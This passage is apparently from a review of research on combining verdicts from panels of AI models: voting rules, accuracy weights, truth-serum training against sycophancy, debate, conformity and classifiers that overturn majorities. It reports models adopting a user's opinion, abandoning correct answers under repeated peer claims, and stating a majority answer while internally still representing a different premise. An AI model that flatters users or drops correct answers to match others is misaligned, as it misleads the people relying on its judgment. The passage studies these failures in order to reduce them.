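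The inverse rule treats agreement between models as evidence that they are right, which can be a serious mistake if they agree because of a shared error. Suppose A and B always give the same verdict because they both rely on comments in the code, C and D work independently, and each of the four is right 70% of the time. When A and B disagree with both C and D, C and D are right 70% of the time, because A and B count as only one independent opinion. Each verdict gets two votes. The ordinary rule predicts 2.28 votes for A and B's verdict, so it picks C and D's. The inverse rule predicts 1.72, so it picks A and B's.

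A team can't always tell from records of agreement which case applies. If A and B are always right and C and D guess, the four models agree exactly as often as they would if A and B also guessed but always gave the same answer as each other. The team needs some checked answers to distinguish the two cases.

Ai and colleagues also weight votes by accuracy. With *K* possible answers, a model that is right with probability *x* gets the weight

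ln((*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*)).

For a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The fifth reviewer, with a 90% record, would outvote four colleagues with 60% records. If errors are independent, no other way of combining the answers is more accurate. Ai and colleagues estimated the models' accuracy without knowing the right answers, either by finding the accuracies that best fit how often the models agreed or by treating the inverse rule's choices as correct. The two methods gave the same results for the panel in the table, which consisted of GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models.

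| Task | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Inverse rule | Accuracy weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting whether mothers will listen to a health message | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but statistically significant. Ai and colleagues tested 16 panels. On the exam questions, the ordinary rule did worse than a majority vote in all 16, as their theory predicts. But on choosing between replies, it did better in 15 of the 16, so at least one of the theory's assumptions probably doesn't hold for that task.

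A correct minority needs the most help when several models make the same mistake. On 13,886 exam questions, at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote got 17.2% of these questions right, the inverse rule 18.7%, and accuracy weights 24.8%.

### Training a model to report its own belief

Surprise-based scoring has worked better on a single model's own answers. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) compared the probability a model assigns to an answer after the question with the probability it assigns to the same answer after a bare question mark. The method picks the answer with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second. For example, "Amsterdam" may be a likely answer in many contexts, but asking which Dutch city is home to the government makes "The Hague" much more likely than it would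 otherwise be.

On 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer. With one LLaMA-2 model, it corrected 313 wrong answers but changed 120 correct answers to wrong ones. These models are long out of date, and the method does not use a panel of reviewers. It corrects for answers that are common everywhere, which is a different problem from several reviewers sharing a false belief.

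Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt its user's opinion. During training, the small model SmolLM3 read a true-or-false question with a user's opinion and responded 64 times. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true". The serum's scores for these responses were the training reward, so training did not require known correct answers.

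Suppose the model leans towards "true" on half of all questions and towards "false" on the rest, and 90% of its honest responses follow the lean. On a question where it leans towards "true", the user says "false" and 20% of responses copy the user, so 72% of all responses answer "true". If each response includes the best prediction its own evidence allows, the average prediction for "true" is only 56.4%, because responses whose evidence favours "false" predict few "true" answers. Answering "true" earns an information score of ln(0.72/0.564) = 0.24. The same calculation gives −0.30 for "false", so copying the user loses reward.

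After training, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. Mytsyk and colleagues then repeated the training with other rewards. The table shows the difference in how often answers changed, in percentage points.

| Reward | Prompt asking only for an answer | Prompt also asking for a prediction |
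|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | −24.0 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 | +0.5 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed total payment | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| Prediction score alone | −13.6 | −20.9 |
| Known right answers | −18.0 | −21.9 |

Of the four serums, only the Bayesian and peer versions give rarer answers a higher reward, and only those two significantly reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward caused the reduction. The prediction score casts doubt on this because it worked nearly as well alone, even though it doesn't depend on the answer. They can't explain why it worked. Another possible reason the robust versions failed is that they compare each response with only two others, which makes the reward noisier.

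When the researchers trained a model on the information score without the prediction score, it gave the same answer to almost everything. The full serum also had little effect on true-or-false questions for three of the five models they tried. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test questions. Training on examples with known answers worked slightly better with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the serum makes most sense where such answers are scarce.

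### A truthful report of a false belief

These gains are consistent with the failures of polling. SmolLM3 could already answer most of the questions, since it was right 80% of the time even under pressure, and training mainly had to stop it from abandoning its correct answers. The models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled faced no pressure from a user, so their mistakes probably came from false beliefs. SmolLM3's 64 responses also share its false beliefs, which makes polling them a poor way to find out what is true, though not what the model believes.

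In the example of the 64 responses, the rewards would be the same if the model's lean were mistaken. Responses that repeat the false belief would still earn 0.24, and those that follow a user who is right would still earn −0.30. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error.

This kind of training could therefore help or hurt a correct minority. An AI reviewer that notices the missing check in function 7 but tends to defer to the patch's author might learn to report it. An AI judge that trusts the comment might become less willing to accept the fifth reviewer's objection. The flip rate counts every changed answer as a failure, even a change from wrong to right, so a low rate could mean that a judge resists pressure or that it ignores evidence. Before using the serum to train a judge, a team would need to test it with users who give good reasons for their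 view and measure how often the judge changes a wrong answer.

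## What happens to a correct minority in a panel of models

The polls in the last section collected each model's answer separately. Many systems instead let models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, although the models don't have to defend assigned sides. If five AI reviewers discussed the image-file patch this way, the one that noticed the skipped check could persuade the others, remain the only one objecting or adopt their answer.

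### How often the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and had two chances to revise. Over 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, the final vote split two to one 686 times, and the lone model was right in 175 of those cases, or 25.5%. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. Siding with the lone model in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

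How often the lone model was right depended heavily on the type of question. It was right in 47% of splits on common-sense questions, but in only 14% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

The paper attributes the one-in-four rate to correlated errors, but independent errors can produce the same rate. If three reviewers are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the lone dissenter will be right in exactly 25% of splits. Under the same assumptions, a reviewer outnumbered four to one would be right less than 4% of the time. The fifth reviewer's objection deserves more weight than that figure implies because her four colleagues all relied on the same comment.

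Outvoted minorities also account for many errors in fact checking. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three model judges on claims that included some with conflicting evidence, where the correct verdict was to report the conflict. On one dataset, the majority wrongly took a side on 18.7% of these conflicting claims. In almost half of these errors, one judge had correctly reported a conflict but the other two outvoted it. Accepting a report of conflict from any single judge cut the error rate to 10.0%, though this rule will also let through more false reports. When the judges chose from a less specific set of verdicts, all three took a side on 71% of the conflicting claims, so there was no correct minority in those cases.

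### When members of a majority change their minds

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested small teams of models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The models discussed one character at a time and could then revise their answers. Models that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Models that began in a wrong majority ended up right much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one team.

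Wu and colleagues then estimated how each kind of change affected the share of characters a team identified correctly. Leaving a wrong majority had the largest positive effect, especially on harder puzzles. In a team of three, one such change can turn a wrong vote into a right one, while a model that stays in a correct majority doesn't change the result. But the estimate is only an association, and these corrections may be more common in teams that would have done well anyway.

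Other results from the same study are more encouraging. Models in a correct minority kept their answers more often than models in a wrong minority corrected theirs. Discussion raised the share of six-character puzzles solved from 6% to 47%. Some of this gain may come from the extra time to reason or from a stronger model, which could break ties. Teams scored about 8.5 percentage points higher when they began without a clear majority, other things being equal. Disagreement similarly helped the human groups that chose among job candidates.

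A model in a correct minority may be more likely to keep its answer if some of its peers also reject the wrong one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed models among seven peers and varied how many were allies that rejected the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models conformed to that answer.

| Allies among seven peers | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
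|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

According to the paper, a single ally is enough to stop people from conforming. The large models also conformed less with each ally, but the smaller ones seemed to go by the number on each side and gave up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to losing their majority. A second reviewer who found the overflow would therefore do little to help a small model hold out against the rest.

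### Pressure from colleagues or from repetition

*Conformity* means changing one's answer to match the group without a new reason. A model may also switch just because an answer keeps appearing in its prompt. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model answered correctly, they showed it six lines asserting the wrong answer it had found most plausible, then asked again.

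| What the model saw | Correct answers it abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect appeared even when the lines had no speaker, and attributing them to numbered people slightly weakened it. Six lines asserting the right answer also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers. Some of the switching was instability, since the model moved to a wrong answer 25.7% of the time even when the lines repeated its own right answer.

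In the patch review, four approvals that all cite the same comment show the fifth reviewer the same claim four times. Hu and Qu found that repeating one line could sway a model more than adding new speakers. A team might therefore reduce the pressure on that reviewer by showing each distinct argument once and leaving out the vote count, though Hu and Qu did not test this.

### What a model that gives in still represents

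A model that switches to the majority's answer may have changed its belief or only its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside four open-weight models for signs of which had happened. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and neither the model nor the peers mentioned the intermediate step, Spain.

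Just before the model answered again, Ni and Zou used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal activity into words it was disposed to produce. They measured how often "Spain" ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted how often an unrelated country did. A score of 0.22 means that the rate for the original country, or other intermediate step, was 22 percentage points higher than the rate for the unrelated one. The scores below are for models that gave in.

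| Model | Gave in | Score | Gave in with its first answer hidden | Score with its first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The researchers chose their hypotheses and which layers to read before running these tests. The results are good evidence that models can state the majority's answer while still representing a premise of their own. Hiding the first answer means the models could not have read the premise back from it.

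However, a model may work out from the question's mention of the Sagrada Familia that the country is Spain, yet not use this to conclude that the answer is Madrid. On average, models that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original premise, the smaller Qwen model returned to its first answer in 41% of attempts, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. The larger Qwen model did so in 19%, compared with 9%, and the other two models didn't respond to the intervention. The researchers picked the most effective strength after seeing the results.

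A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the scores of three of the four fell almost to zero, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

Reading these hidden premises did not produce better votes. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on their internal activity was right 69% to 79% of the time after one round, compared with 71% to 81% for their stated answers. In the scripted tests, every model that gave in had stated the right answer before hearing from its peers, so a team could recover that answer by saving it.

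### Voting before talking

The simplest way to protect a minority is to have every reviewer answer alone and count those answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared this with voting after two rounds of discussion. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and gave them common-sense, general-knowledge and school mathematics questions. The vote on first answers was more accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the differences were small, but discussion lowered one team's accuracy on general knowledge by 12 points; two of that team's members were weak models. Six of the ten teams improved after discussion in mathematics, where it may be easier for a model to check another model's working.

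Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. They gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief and others a false one, with one side outnumbering the other by one judge. Each judge read a debate, and the panel then either voted immediately or discussed the question until its members agreed.

| Panel and method | Right when most judges had the true belief | Right when most had the false belief | Right overall |
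|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, vote | 95.5% | 12.1% | 53.8% |
| Three judges, vote weighted by confidence | 95.5% | 15.2% | 55.3% |
| Three judges, forced consensus | 81.9% | 8.1% | 44.0% |
| Seven judges, vote | 91.9% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| Seven judges, vote weighted by confidence | 81.3% | 42.9% | 62.1% |

Voting beat forced consensus by almost ten points (*p* < 0.001 after correction for the number of tests). The researchers counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and these made up 4.1% of the total, so up to four of those points may come from the scoring.

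Voting helped mainly by protecting correct majorities from being talked out of their answer. It did little for a correct minority, since panels of three with a false majority still reached the wrong verdict 88% of the time. Weighting seven judges' votes by confidence doubled the success rate of panels with a false majority, but it also overruled more correct majorities. The net gain of about six points is encouraging, though Carro and colleagues report no significance test for it. The planted beliefs affected the judges' confidence, so these weights may work differently for errors that arise naturally.

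Discussion didn't help people either. When people who had read a debate talked it over in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

### Choosing who sits on the panel

Carro and colleagues also let panels discuss the debate without having to agree. In panels of copies of one model, minority judges changed their answers more often than majority judges (25.1% against 8.2% with three judges, *p* < 0.001). The table shows what happened to minority judges with true and false beliefs in these panels and in more diverse ones.

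| Panel | True-belief judges who abandoned the right answer | False-belief judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Correct minority judges seem to have switched more often than incorrect ones in uniform panels, but the evidence is weak. In panels of three copies, the rates were 29.3% and 21.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.14, or 0.55 after correction). The pattern reversed in diverse panels, and the reversal was significant with seven judges (*p* < 0.001) but not with three (*p* = 0.21).

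Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1% (*p* = 0.13). It isn't clear what kind of diversity helped, because the diverse judges differed both in underlying model and in the personal characteristics the researchers assigned them. The planted false beliefs were also weaker in the diverse panels, which may have made wrong judges easier to correct.

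Adding more judges of the same kind brings little benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. This matches the standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation. Doubling the panel to 20 at the same correlation would raise its worth only to about 4.0.

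A team could instead look for reviewers who notice what the others miss. Suppose it has 20 patches, each with one known flaw. The best reviewer catches 16 of the flaws. The second best catches 15, but the best reviewer also caught 14 of those, so together they find 17. A third reviewer catches only eight, but these include the four that the best one missed, so the best and third reviewers together would find all 20.

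*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for choosing models on this principle, using a few hundred questions with known answers. The chosen models pass their answers and reasoning to a summariser model, which decides the final answer. The methods add one model at a time because trying every team is impractical, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20. In tests on three reasoning benchmarks, these methods were more reliable than choosing models for accuracy or variety alone.

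The summariser's own knowledge matters too. In an example that Zhang and colleagues admit is artificial, the summariser has one yes-or-no clue, and two of the four available models have one each. The right answer is "yes" if an odd number of the three clues are "yes". Each model's clue is worthless alone, and the two models rarely disagree, so they look both inaccurate and redundant. But the summariser is always right when it has both their clues, and no other pair of models raises its accuracy above 90%. Choosing models by accuracy or by disagreement would select the other two, which are each right 80% of the time.

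For the patch review, the questions with known answers would have to include flaws hidden by misleading comments. Otherwise, selecting on them would not favour a reviewer who ignores comments and traces the callers.

### Deciding when to overturn the vote

*Minority Sentinel* leaves the panel unchanged and tries to predict when its majority is wrong. It trains a classifier built from decision trees on 22 features of each discussion, including whether the lone model held its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by assessing the arguments without seeing the right answer. The classifier estimates the probability that the lone model is right and reverses the vote if that probability exceeds a threshold.

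| Who decides on the 686 split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| The classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The classifier was right in 81.2% of its 48 reversals, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 90%. It reversed rarely and recovered only 22.3% of the correct minorities.

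The paper attributes GPT-4o's poor result to blind spots it shared with the panel, but the rarity of correct minorities is at least as important. GPT-4o sided with 40% of the lone models that were right and 18% of those that were wrong, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But there were almost three wrong ones for every right one, so most of its reversals were mistakes.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then used to score the method, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. Using one threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points, but they also chose that threshold after seeing the results. Some of the benefit seems real, because every shared threshold between 0.61 and 0.95 improved accuracy and the classifier made each prediction without having trained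 on that question. To use the method on patches, a team would first need a set of disputed reviews in which it had checked who was right.

These remedies help the team recover a right answer, but none of them rewards the reviewer who gave it. If the team still rewards agreement, training could eventually leave no correct minority for the classifier to find.

The team could base payments on the reversals, treating the classifier or GPT-4o as a judge. The table applies the earlier formulas for a judge's rulings to the figures above. Like the paper, it counts the majority as right in the other 511 splits, although both sides could be wrong on some questions.

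| Judge | Correct objections upheld | False objections upheld | Reward-to-penalty ratios that pay only correct objectors on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 22% | 1.8% | 3.5 to 56 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 18% | 1.5 to 4.4 |

Even GPT-4o, whose reversals made the panel less accurate, could therefore be used to set rewards that favour correct objectors. If the reward were three times the penalty *C*, a correct objection would gain 0.6*C* on average and a false one would lose about 0.26*C*. The classifier allows a much wider range of rewards, but a model trained on its decisions could learn to imitate the behaviour the classifier looks for. In six of the classifier's nine wrong reversals, the lone model was mistaken but behaved much like a correct dissenter, for example by holding its position or offering what looked like new arguments.
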